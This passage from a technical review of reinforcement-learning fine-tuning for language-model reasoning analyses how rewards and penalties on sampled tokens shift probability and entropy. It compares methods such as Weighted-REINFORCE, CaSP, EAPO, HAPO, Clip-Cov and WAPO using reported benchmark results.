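Zhu and colleagues explain their results with a gradient calculation for a single token. They write the loss in terms of the token's probability p_u, whereas the REINFORCE loss uses log p_u. Since the gradient of p_u is p_u times the gradient of log p_u, their logit step is

Δz = ηw p_u(e_u − p)

This has the same direction as the step used so far, but its length is multiplied by p_u. That factor is 0.5 for A and 0.05 for D, so the formula makes a penalty on D look far weaker than it is.

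The factor p_u is correct in a sum over all possible tokens, where each token's reward is weighted by its probability. When the model samples its tokens, they already appear in proportion to their probabilities, so multiplying by p_u would count the probability twice. Zhu and colleagues' training code avoids this by dividing p_u by its value at the time of sampling. On the first update after sampling, this cancels the factor and leaves the usual ηw(e_u − p).

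Zhu and colleagues draw three conclusions about penalties. First, tokens with probabilities near 1, such as routine grammatical words in a wrong answer, barely change, because the step on their logit contains the factor 1 − p_u. With η = 0.1, a penalty lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.99 by only 0.001. Second, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, which the researchers describe as passing probability to plausible alternatives. Third, once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, wrong-only training stops changing its answers to that problem.

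The first and third conclusions also hold for the actual training step. The second depends on which token training penalises. The extra factor makes the difficult case hard to see because it shrinks the penalties on unlikely tokens.

### Weighted-REINFORCE

Weighted-REINFORCE trains on both right and wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by λ = 0.1, so a right answer has a weight of 0.1 and a wrong one has a weight of −1. In the table, this method ties for the best pass@1 on MATH and has the best pass@256 on AIME 2025.

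Changing λ, like changing a baseline, shifts the balance between raising and lowering the probabilities of sampled tokens. It does not change the direction of the average update at a single position, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, right-only training has a baseline of 0, ordinary REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 has 0.5, Weighted-REINFORCE has 0.91 and wrong-only training has 1. Among the three methods that Zhu and colleagues tested, MATH pass@256 rises with the baseline, from 91.2% for right-only training to 96.7% for Weighted-REINFORCE and 96.9% for wrong-only training.

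Wrong-only training, which has the highest baseline, made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of updates, while Weighted-REINFORCE did not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stable training may need some positive reinforcement, and that wrong-only training might work best as a warm-up.

A later comparison was less favourable to Weighted-REINFORCE. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a different set of problems. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 41.6% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 43.8% with GRPO. Weighted-REINFORCE still had the better pass@32 on the 2024 AIME, at 58.2% to GRPO's 50.8%. This lead was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had reinforcement learning, at 66.1% to 64.8%, and both scores were below the 71.6% that the model achieved before the additional training.

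### Do penalties help the alternatives or the top candidate?

Peng and colleagues dispute the idea that penalties generally protect alternatives. They argue that rewards move probability towards the top-ranked token because the model samples it most often, and that penalties do the same through the squeezing effect. If they are right, weighting all penalties more heavily relative to rewards, as Weighted-REINFORCE does, would also strengthen the squeezing effect.

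Both accounts can hold because the effect of a penalty depends on which token is penalized. A penalty raises every unsampled logit, but unsampled tokens with probabilities below the threshold τ = S − p_u still become less likely. Penalizing the dominant token therefore makes every alternative more likely, as Zhu and colleagues expect, while penalizing a very unlikely token may make only the dominant token more likely, as Peng and colleagues warn.

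The collision probability S measures the overall effect, since it rises when the distribution becomes more concentrated. In the four-token example, to first order:

| Penalised token | Its probability | Change in S | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.009 | Spreads probability |
| B | 0.30 | +0.008 | Concentrates it |
| C | 0.15 | +0.011 | Concentrates it |
| D | 0.05 | +0.008 | Concentrates it |

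B is fairly likely, but about 95% of the probability it loses goes to A. Spreading probability here requires penalizing A itself.

The model draws A as often as the other three tokens combined, so if all four were equally likely to lead to a wrong answer, the spreading and concentrating effects would cancel on average. On-policy penalties therefore spread probability when the model's most likely token leads to wrong answers more often than the others do, and concentrate it when that token leads to them less often.

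A related worry is that penalties on other tokens could strengthen a dominant token that is itself wrong. This can't happen on average if every token at the position leads either always to a right answer or always to a wrong one. Let W be the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong tokens, R the same sum for the right tokens, and r̄ the total probability of the right tokens. The average change in log p for a wrong dominant token is

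−η[r̄(p_max − W) + (1 − r̄)R]

No wrong token has a probability above p_max, so W is at most p_max and the change is never positive. A single penalty on another token can still raise the dominant wrong token's probability, but over many draws the penalties on the dominant token itself outweigh these gains.

The guarantee fails if some tokens lead to right answers only some of the time. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 and lead to right answers 20%, 0% and 100% of the time. The model's average success rate is 24%, so the first token is slightly worse than average. It still gains probability on average, because penalties on the second token raise the first token's probability more than its own penalties lower it.

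### Tracking the leading candidates during training

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, on right answers only, and on wrong answers only. During each kind of training, they recorded the log-probabilities of the first, second and third most likely tokens at each position, averaged over the model's answers.

Under GRPO, the log-probability of the sampled token moved towards that of the top candidate, so the model sampled its most likely token more often. Training on only right answers sped this up, and training on only wrong answers slowed it but did not stop it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO brought the top candidate's average log-probability close to 0, while those of the second and third candidates fell below −8 and −10. Those values correspond to probabilities of about 0.0003 and 0.00005, although positions where the alternatives are extremely unlikely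 strongly affect an average of logarithms.

The slower movement under wrong-only training is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' entropy measurements. Peng and colleagues interpret the fact that the movement persists as a sign of the squeezing effect. But any training that makes a usually correct first choice more reliable also raises that choice's probability, and the averages don't separate this increase from any caused by penalties on unlikely tokens.

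Concentration at one position limits how many different answers the model can start. If K answers reach the same position, the expected number of different next tokens is

Σ_v [1 − (1 − p_v)^K]

In the four-token example, eight sampled answers contain 3.0 different tokens on average. If A had a probability of 0.97 and the other three tokens 0.01 each, the average would be about 1.2.

Peng and colleagues also built a small example with no neural network. A program makes three choices in a row, each from A, B, C and D, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. Under GRPO, the program collapsed onto one of them, BDC. Since each position had its own probabilities, shared parameters can't have caused the collapse. Adding an entropy bonus kept all six rewarded sequences but also spread probability to useless choices, so only 48% of the program's sequences earned a reward.

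### Preserving the leading candidates

Peng and colleagues' own method, Candidate-aware Support Preservation (CaSP), kept all six sequences with 100% accuracy. It makes two changes to GRPO and applies them only at the 20% of positions in each answer where the model's entropy is highest.

The first change concerns right answers. CaSP replaces the target e_u in the logit step with

(1 − α)e_u + (α/N) Σ_n e_{v_n}

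where v_1 to v_N are the N most probable tokens. The mathematics experiments used α = 0.01 and N = 3. If training rewards A in the four-token example, the target becomes 0.9933 for A and 0.0033 each for B and C. This hardly changes the step while A's probability is 0.50. But if A's probability exceeds 0.9933, a reward lowers its logit, so the smoothing gives repeated rewards a stopping point short of certainty.

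CaSP's second change, which applies to wrong answers, multiplies the penalty by 1.1 if the sampled token was the model's most probable token and leaves other penalties unchanged. By the calculation above, this strengthens only penalties that spread probability at their own position.

The table gives Peng and colleagues' averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pass@256 | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct pass@1 | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct pass@256 |
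|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 76.4 | 14.2 | 68.9 |
| GRPO | 41.7 | 76.1 | 23.3 | 69.5 |
| Right answers only | 39.5 | 72.5 | 20.6 | 67.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 39.5 | 80.3 | 22.5 | 69.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 41.5 | 80.2 | 22.4 | 68.1 |
| CaSP | 43.4 | 80.5 | 24.0 | 70.8 |

For Qwen, the results reproduce Zhu and colleagues' main finding that wrong-only training preserves pass@256 and right-only training reduces it. The differences are much smaller for Llama. CaSP's advantage is mainly in pass@1, since its pass@256 on Qwen is almost the same as with wrong-only training. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little here, because two evaluations of CaSP at the same temperature gave a pass@256 of 78.0% and 84.0% on the 2024 AIME.

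CaSP also helped a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. GRPO raised its pass@1 from 29.4% to 46.5% but lowered its pass@128 from 75.9% to 71.6%. The better version of CaSP raised both, to 49.0% and 76.5%. With 1,024 attempts on the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 80.8% of problems before training, 76.7% after GRPO and 85.6% after CaSP.

Each change worked on its own. With the stronger penalties alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 42.8% at pass@1 and 79.9% at pass@256; with the smoothing alone, 42.8% and 78.9%. Applying the method at every position cut pass@1 to 34.1%, probably because many positions have only one suitable token. The smoothing also helps bad tokens in the top N and can't help good alternatives ranked below it.

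The greatest difference between methods came from logic puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B initially solved only 3.1% of the SynLogic puzzles on the first attempt.

| Training | SynLogic pass@1 | SynLogic pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 34.0 | 48.6 |
| Right answers only | 27.3 | 43.6 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| CaSP | 34.6 | 55.1 |

Weighted-REINFORCE failed completely. With about 3 right answers in every 100, the rewards have a total weight of roughly 0.3 and the penalties 97, so nearly all the training only pushes the model away from wrong answers. Right-only training raised pass@128 by about 15 points, so the loss of diversity it caused in the mathematics experiments is not a general rule. When a model can hardly solve a task at all, learning one working method may help more than preserving the alternatives. CaSP had an advantage in this comparison because its runs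 began with 50 steps of ordinary GRPO.

### Starting with several strong candidates

Besides changing the weights, another way to make penalties useful is to give the model several good candidates before reinforcement learning starts, so that a penalty on one moves probability mainly to the others. RRV and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 64 correct solutions to each of about 7,100 school mathematics problems. They prompted it to use different strategies from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or dividing a problem into parts. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then trained it with GRPO.

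Fine-tuning on 16 solutions per problem before GRPO prevented the drop in pass@64 that GRPO caused on its own. The model's average pass@64 on six benchmarks was 46.3% before any training and 44.2% after GRPO alone. Fine-tuning raised it to 47.7%, and GRPO then raised it slightly further, to 48.1%.

The variety of solutions mattered more than the number of problems. With the same total of 7,408 solutions, 16 solutions to each of 463 problems gave better results after GRPO than one solution to each of 7,408 problems, at every number of attempts. The solutions also had to be correct. When RRV and colleagues used varied solutions with wrong final answers, the model did worse on all six benchmarks than with GRPO alone.

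They also found that GRPO increased the share of answers combining several strategies, from 23.3% to 56.7% for the model trained on 16 solutions per problem. They attribute this to penalties that make the model switch from one strong candidate to another. This is an interpretation, because GRPO also rewarded right answers and they did not train on wrong answers alone. The sample was also small, with one answer to each 2024 AIME problem.

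### Training on the model's own unlikely answers

*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's failure to keep improving pass@128 to the squeezing effect. Its method, Steering Probability Squeezing, alternates between GRPO and short periods of cross-entropy training. The cross-entropy training uses both right and wrong answers that the model wrote during GRPO, favoring those to which the model assigned low probability.

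A positive update on an unlikely token reverses the squeeze, but training on wrong answers has an obvious drawback. Huo and colleagues limit it by using a learning rate one-thousandth of that in the GRPO stage. The additional stage takes only about 3% of the training time.

The arithmetic supports this idea better than Huo and colleagues' proof, which lowers the penalised token's logit and leaves the others unchanged. By the proof's formula, this multiplies every other probability by the same factor, slightly above 1, so their ratios stay the same. The squeeze depends on the −p term in the gradient, which raises the other logits by different amounts.

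Huo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three amounts of data and tested them on five sets of competition problems, giving 15 comparisons for each model. For the smaller model, their alternating method had a higher pass@128 than GRPO in ten comparisons and the same in five. For the larger model, it was higher in six, the same in three and lower in six. Single-attempt accuracy was sometimes much lower than with GRPO. With 5,000 training problems, the larger model averaged 17.4% on the 2024 AIME after GRPO and 8.9% after the alternating method.

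The method may therefore be more useful for models whose distributions are already narrow. This is how Huo and colleagues explain GRPO's different effects on the two model sizes, but they did not directly measure how much of the narrowing came from penalties on unlikely tokens.

### Which parts of a wrong answer should bear the penalty?

GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer the same negative weight, although only a few of those tokens may have caused the mistake. Two 2026 methods use entropy to redistribute this weight, in opposite directions.

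Yeo and colleagues put more of the penalty on positions where the model was confident. To test whether uncertain positions are worth protecting, they took wrong answers by Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, went back to just before a confident or an uncertain passage, and had the model write 64 new continuations. The smaller model reached the right answer in 7.0% of continuations from confident passages and 16.3% from uncertain ones, and the larger model in 3.2% and 15.9%. A correct continuation was therefore often still possible from uncertain positions in a wrong answer, while confident mistakes tended to recur.

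Their method, Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO), multiplies each token's advantage by a factor proportional to

exp(κ × sign(A) × h)

where A is the answer's advantage and h is the entropy at that position, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In right answers, uncertain positions get the larger weights, and in wrong answers, confident ones do. Dividing by the average factor keeps the answer's total weight the same. With the default κ = log 4, the largest weight in an answer can be up to four times the smallest.

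Yeo and colleagues kept the larger rewards for uncertain positions and varied only the treatment of wrong answers, to isolate the effect of the penalties. The figures are averages for Qwen3-4B-Base on six benchmarks.

| Penalties in wrong answers | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger at confident positions | 31.0% | 61.3% |
| Equal at all positions | 26.7% | 53.8% |
| Stronger at uncertain positions | 25.4% | 52.1% |

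He and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about penalties. They prove that, on average, a token carries no more information about the final reward than the entropy at its position. A position where the model nearly always writes the same token can therefore account for little of the difference between right and wrong answers, although a rare token there could still change a particular answer.

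They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one type of token at a time, sorting tokens by whether the answer was right and whether the entropy was above average. Penalising only uncertain (high-entropy) positions in wrong answers improved the model about 1.5 times as fast as penalising only confident ones, and led to higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Rewarding only confident positions caused entropy to collapse.

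Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO) strengthens both rewards and penalties at uncertain positions and weakens them at confident ones. Average accuracy was 48.6% with HAPO and 43.8% with GRPO. Restoring ordinary penalties at uncertain positions in wrong answers lowered accuracy to 47.2%, the largest drop from removing any one of the four adjustments.

The effect on unsampled tokens partly supports both sides. At a confident position, the model usually samples its dominant token, so most penalties there spread probability to other tokens, as Yeo and colleagues want. But a penalty on a nearly certain token changes its probability very little, even with four times the weight. At an uncertain position, a penalty moves more probability, but it is more likely to fall on a token other than the dominant one and so raise the dominant token's probability. These effects don't show which token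 caused the wrong answer, which both methods use entropy to guess.

The experiments also differ in their models, their training problems and how strongly they adjust token weights. HAPO changes any token's weight by at most 10%, far less than EAPO does. When Yeo and colleagues ran HAPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 24.0% accuracy, compared with 24.5% for GRPO, so they did not reproduce the gain that He and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

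## Which updates lower entropy in reasoning models

Yeo et al. and He et al. use the entropy at a position to decide how strongly to reward or penalise the token there. Each update also changes the entropy. Over long reinforcement-learning runs these changes add up, and entropy often falls close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Whether an update contributes to the fall depends on its weight and on the probability of the sampled token.

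### The entropy change from one update

To first order, a small change in the probabilities changes entropy by −Σ_b log p_b Δp_b, because the changes Δp_b add up to zero. Each Δp_b is p_b times the difference between that token's logit change and the average logit change. Substituting this gives

ΔH = −Σ_b s_b Δz_b, where s_b = p_b(log p_b + H)

With the logit step Δz = ηw(e_u − p), this becomes

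ΔH = −ηw[s_u − Σ_b p_b s_b]

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for GRPO in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, and *STARE* gives the same result. In the four-token example, H is 1.142 and Σ_b p_b s_b is 0.085.

| Sampled token | Probability | s_u | Entropy change, w = +1 | Entropy change, w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.224 | −0.139η | +0.139η |
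| B | 0.30 | −0.019 | +0.104η | −0.104η |
| C | 0.15 | −0.113 | +0.198η | −0.198η |
| D | 0.05 | −0.093 | +0.178η | −0.178η |

Rewarding A lowers entropy, and rewarding any other token raises it. Rewarding the most likely token always lowers entropy unless all tokens are equally likely. Its probability is above exp(−H), where s_b is positive and increases with probability, so it has the largest s_b. *e3* (2025) proves the corresponding result for penalties. If the model samples the most likely token and that token is wrong, a small enough penalty raises entropy.

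For other tokens, a reward raises entropy if the token's probability is below a threshold p* and lowers it if above. *STARE* proves that p* is greater than exp(−H). In the example, exp(−H) is 0.319 and p* is 0.396. The collision probability S, which YSS and colleagues use to separate peaks from valleys, lies between them at 0.365. Since S never exceeds p*, rewarding a valley always raises entropy. Rewarding a peak usually lowers entropy, but raises it if the peak's probability is below p*. With the earlier probabilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, the second token is a peak, but p* is 0.408, so rewarding that token raises entropy by 0.008η.

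Updates on very unlikely tokens still change the entropy. As p_u approaches zero, s_u does too, and the entropy change approaches ηw Σ_b p_b s_b, which is 0.085ηw in the example.

### Why equal weights cancel out

When the model draws the token from its own probabilities, the average of s_u is Σ_b p_b s_b, so the bracket in the formula averages to zero. With a weight of 1 on every draw, updates on A lower entropy by an average of 0.070η per draw, and updates on the other three tokens together raise it by the same amount. If the weights differ, the average change is

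−η Cov(w, s_u)

On average, then, entropy falls only if advantages tend to be higher for tokens with a high s_u, which are mostly the likely ones.

Suppose A and B are right and C and D are wrong. With the average reward as the baseline, the weights are 0.2 for right draws and −0.8 for wrong ones. Entropy changes by −0.039η per draw on average, with −0.008η from rewards and −0.031η from penalties. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the baseline is the success rate, the penalties' share of the average change equals the success rate, here 80%. The bracket averages to zero over all draws, so its totals for right and wrong draws are equal and opposite, and the shares depend only on the sizes of the weights. For a problem the model usually solves, most of the average drop in entropy therefore comes from penalties on its occasional failures.

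Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, argue that entropy collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse because the model samples likely tokens more often. *STARE* gives a similar explanation, but it also proves that frequency alone cannot lower entropy, because rarer tokens have larger effects that balance it exactly. For entropy to fall, likely tokens must also have higher advantages. Wang and colleagues tracked the covariance during training and found that its entropy-lowering values were larger than its entropy-raising ones. They suggest that models tend to reach right answers through likely, "safe" responses, while exploratory ones more often fail.

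### The covariance law

An earlier version of this result comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Their general law, for any small change in the logits, is

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p_b, Δz_b)

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model. This is the same quantity as −Σ_b s_b Δz_b. They then insert the average logit change for two kinds of gradient, with A_b as the advantage of token b:

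- For the plain policy gradient, Δz_b = ηp_b A_b, so ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p_b, p_b A_b).
- For the natural policy gradient, Δz_b = ηA_b, so ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p_b, A_b).

Because advantages average to zero, the plain version equals −η Cov(A_u, s_u), the average derived above. When A and B are right, the natural version gives an entropy change of −0.206η instead of −0.039η. The two versions can also differ in sign, because the threshold probability that separates lowering entropy from raising it is exp(−H) in the natural version instead of p*. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14 and only the second earns a reward, entropy rises on average under the plain gradient and falls under the natural one. The usual summary, that rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy and rewarding rare ones raises it, is reliable only for tokens whose probabilities are well away from these thresholds.

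### Entropy and accuracy in training runs

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at first and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

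Accuracy R followed entropy closely along the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data but hardly at all on which of three reinforcement-learning algorithms they used. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. A fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 predicts a gain of 0.54a, and using up the last 0.1 adds only 0.11a. From the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

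Cui and colleagues conclude that models trade entropy for accuracy. The close fit between the two does not establish this, because both change steadily as training proceeds. They also note that studies with other models or off-policy data found different entropy patterns. Their remedies depart from the fitted relationship too, since they keep entropy higher and improve accuracy.

Tests of the covariance law have had mixed results. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on-policy, treating each whole answer as one action, the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak rank correlations between the covariance terms and measured entropy changes, and suggested that the mismatch arises because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, whereas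 real training uses a different optimiser.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, report much better agreement. In 11 training runs of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, the law predicted the direction of entropy change between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, with a median relative error of 12.7%. However, they applied the general law to logit changes measured across the whole vocabulary, which tests the arithmetic that links logits to entropy. *Revisiting Entropy* also tests whether advantages predict the logit changes.

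### How clipping shifts the balance

PPO and GRPO clip a token's update based on the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. The gradient becomes zero once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high for tokens in right answers, or falls below 1 − ε_low for tokens in wrong answers. Both ε_high and ε_low are commonly 0.2.

This rule mainly affects unlikely tokens, because an update changes their probabilities by a larger proportion. In the four-token example with η = 0.1, two rewards raise D's probability by about 28%, which exceeds the 20% limit, while A's needs about seven rewards to pass that limit. A probability that starts above 0.833 can never rise by 20%. Wang and colleagues cite measurements from DAPO in which the maximum probability of clipped tokens was around 0.15.

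The upper clipping limit therefore blocks updates that reward rare tokens, which would have raised entropy, and the lower limit blocks updates that penalize rare tokens, which would have lowered it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in theory and confirm it in experiments in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*.

DAPO raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, so that rare but useful tokens could gain more probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.0128 before clipping removes its gradient, instead of 0.012. *DLER* (2025), which trains models to reason in fewer words, also found that clipping often removed the gradient from unlikely tokens at high-entropy positions, many of them transitions that begin a reasoning step. With a higher limit, entropy rose again after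 an initial fall.

Clipping is not the only cause of entropy collapse. Entropy also fell in the on-policy run by Cui and colleagues, which did not use clipping. Even when clipping is used, it has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every probability ratio is 1. For the same reason, raising the upper clipping limit does little when training stays close to on-policy, as *STARE* notes.

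### Acting on the tokens that change entropy most

Cui and colleagues limit updates on tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov randomly selects a small share of tokens with positive covariance and drops their gradients, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the largest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation page for their code, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher than under GRPO once GRPO's entropy had levelled off.

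*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen et al., 2026) tested the same methods as baselines for its own method. The table gives each source's reported average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, verl | Qwen2.5-32B, verl | Qwen2.5-7B, Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | – | – |
| GRPO with the higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 30.9 | 41.5 |
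| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 31.6 | 41.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 31.6 | 41.9 |

The gains were large only for the 32-billion-parameter model, and Clip-Cov did not help Qwen3-14B. Lin and colleagues' method reached 32.6% and 44.0%. It includes a KL penalty only on tokens that have a positive advantage and whose entropy is falling. They argue that rewards lower entropy and penalties raise it, which is true of likely tokens but not of rare ones.

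Wang and colleagues first tested whether s_u predicts the direction of entropy change. When they trained on right answers but kept only the gradients of tokens with positive s_u, entropy fell. Keeping only those with negative s_u made it rise. Both effects reversed in wrong answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with GRPO, dropping gradients in wrong answers for tokens whose s_u was unusually far from the average. They used two versions of this method, one with the average over the batch and the other with the average over the vocabulary at that position.

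The batch version raised the smaller model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 16.9% to 19.7% and its pass@32 from 50.0% to 56.7%. On 500 held-out training problems, the vocabulary version raised the larger model's average accuracy from 53.0% to 61.9%. Gains on three other models were mostly below two points, and a few scores fell slightly.

*STARE* increases the weights of the least likely tokens in right answers, and in one version also reduces the penalties on the least likely tokens in wrong answers. It does this only while average entropy is below a target. Let Λ be the batch's net pressure towards lower entropy, and Γ the total upward pressure from rare tokens in right answers. Multiplying the weights of those rare tokens by W stops the fall when

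W = 1 + Λ/Γ

The paper argues that this value is close to 1 for long answers, because most tokens have little effect on whether the whole answer is right, so the contributions to Λ nearly cancel. The argument is weaker at positions where one token settles the outcome, as in the four-token example, which would need a W of about 7.2.

In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, *STARE* kept entropy near its target, and its average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME was 4% to 8% higher than that of DAPO and other baselines. Its 7-billion-parameter runs stayed stable for more than 5,000 steps, and its 14- and 32-billion-parameter runs for more than 1,500.

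Zhang and colleagues' method, PAPO, keeps both kinds of update but changes their balance during training. When entropy falls quickly, PAPO gives more weight to entropy-raising updates and less to entropy-lowering ones, and it relaxes this correction as the fall slows. They chose this design after training on each kind separately. Entropy-raising updates alone preserved variety but hardly improved reward, while entropy-lowering updates alone improved reward early and then stalled as entropy collapsed. A small fraction of the updates accounted for much of the total entropy change. Those that raised entropy often involved connecting words such as "and" and "first", and those that lowered it often involved "find", "values" and "final". In tests on mathematics and tool use, PAPO outperformed the methods they compared it with.

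### The dispute over penalties on unlikely tokens

These papers largely agree that penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy, but they disagree about whether training should penalise such tokens. Wang and colleagues weaken these penalties to prevent entropy collapse, as does *STARE*. *CE-GPPO* (2025) instead preserves gradients that ordinary clipping would remove, including those of unlikely tokens in wrong answers.

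Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, deliberately allow more of these penalties. They loosen both clipping limits for unlikely tokens and tighten them for likely ones. The flexible upper limit steadily raised entropy, and the flexible lower limit reduced it. One of their three schedules starts with the flexible upper limit to encourage exploration, then switches to the flexible lower limit halfway through so that the model settles on good answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with all three schedules and report better results than with fixed limits.

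They justify the looser lower limit partly by saying that unlikely tokens have limited influence on the overall distribution. This is wrong for a single update at a peaked position. In the earlier example with one token at 0.95 and fifty at 0.001, penalising one of the fifty changes the dominant token's probability about 19 times as much as penalising the dominant token itself. However, the model samples each of the fifty only once in 1,000 draws on average.

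Measurements by Yu and colleagues also suggest that a few tokens in wrong answers can have a large effect on entropy. For sampled tokens, they added up the positive covariance contributions, which lower entropy. In wrong answers, the 1% of tokens with the largest contributions supplied 70% to 99% of the total in most trained models, compared with 5% to 18% in right answers. This fits the idea that occasional penalties on rare tokens have large effects, although the figures measure how concentrated the contributions are, not how large the totals are.

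In the most direct test, YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems four times, each time using only one combination of token type and advantage sign.

| Tokens updated | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks in right answers | Fell | Stable, but reward soon levelled off |
| Valleys in right answers | Rose | Text became increasingly random |
| Peaks in wrong answers | Rose | Text became increasingly random |
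| Valleys in wrong answers | Fell | Reward often improved early, then training collapsed |

The last row supports limiting penalties on unlikely tokens. But when YSS and colleagues trained the same model with DAPO on a question-answering task, a stricter lower limit, which blocks more of these penalties, did not stabilise training or reduce entropy. With too few of these penalties, entropy-raising updates can push a model towards random text. The right strength for the penalties therefore depends on whether a run risks too little entropy or too much. The formula also does not distinguish between an unlikely token that is a mistake worth removing and one that starts a useful alternative.

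YSS and colleagues avoid the choice by removing all penalties. Their method, Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and trains only on answers with a positive advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, its average step is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by one minus the success rate. In the four-token example, where the model succeeds 80% of the time, WAPO therefore lowers entropy a fifth as fast, by 0.008η per draw instead of 0.039η.

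They compared WAPO with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO (a variant that clips whole answers instead of tokens), using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets and two question-answering datasets. In runs of up to 600 steps, WAPO matched or exceeded the other methods in final accuracy and pass@k. Its gains were clearest where the others collapsed. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that training only on right answers usually reduced pass@k. This may be because their rewards had the same weight however often the model succeeded, whereas WAPO's rewards shrink as the success rate rises.

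### When low entropy is mode collapse

A fall in entropy counts as mode collapse only if good alternatives disappear. Yu and colleagues make this distinction by splitting the entropy of whole answers. With q as the success rate,

H(answer) = H(right or wrong) + q H(answer | right) + (1 − q) H(answer | wrong)

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, using two methods equally often, and otherwise gives one of eight equally likely wrong answers. Its entropy is 2.08 nats. If training removes only the wrong answers, entropy falls to 0.69 nats without mode collapse, because both methods remain equally common. If training then removes one of the methods, entropy falls to zero, and this drop is mode collapse.

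Wrong answers often account for much of a model's entropy. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 problems, running each of six reinforcement-learning methods once per model. In all 12 trained models, average token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in right ones. This was still true when they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions.

They also grouped correct, validly reasoned answers by solution method and calculated the effective number of methods, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution over methods. If all the methods used are equally common, this equals the number of methods. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model, in percent. The last column compares the effective number with its value before training.

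| Training | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 pass@64 | Solution methods retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 |

Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest token entropy but retained 96% of the effective number of methods, and its pass@64 did not fall. GTPO, which limits entropy growth, brought entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. It still improved accuracy, but it lost more methods than any other approach and had the lowest pass@64. Models with similarly low entropy can therefore lose quite different amounts of variety. Trained models that retained more methods tended to have a higher pass@64, but the evidence is weak because there were only five or six models at each size.

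Higher entropy is not necessarily better either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes some low-entropy runs as productive sharpening. In another run, entropy stayed high while accuracy rose and fell repeatedly. The collection recommends reading entropy together with validation scores.

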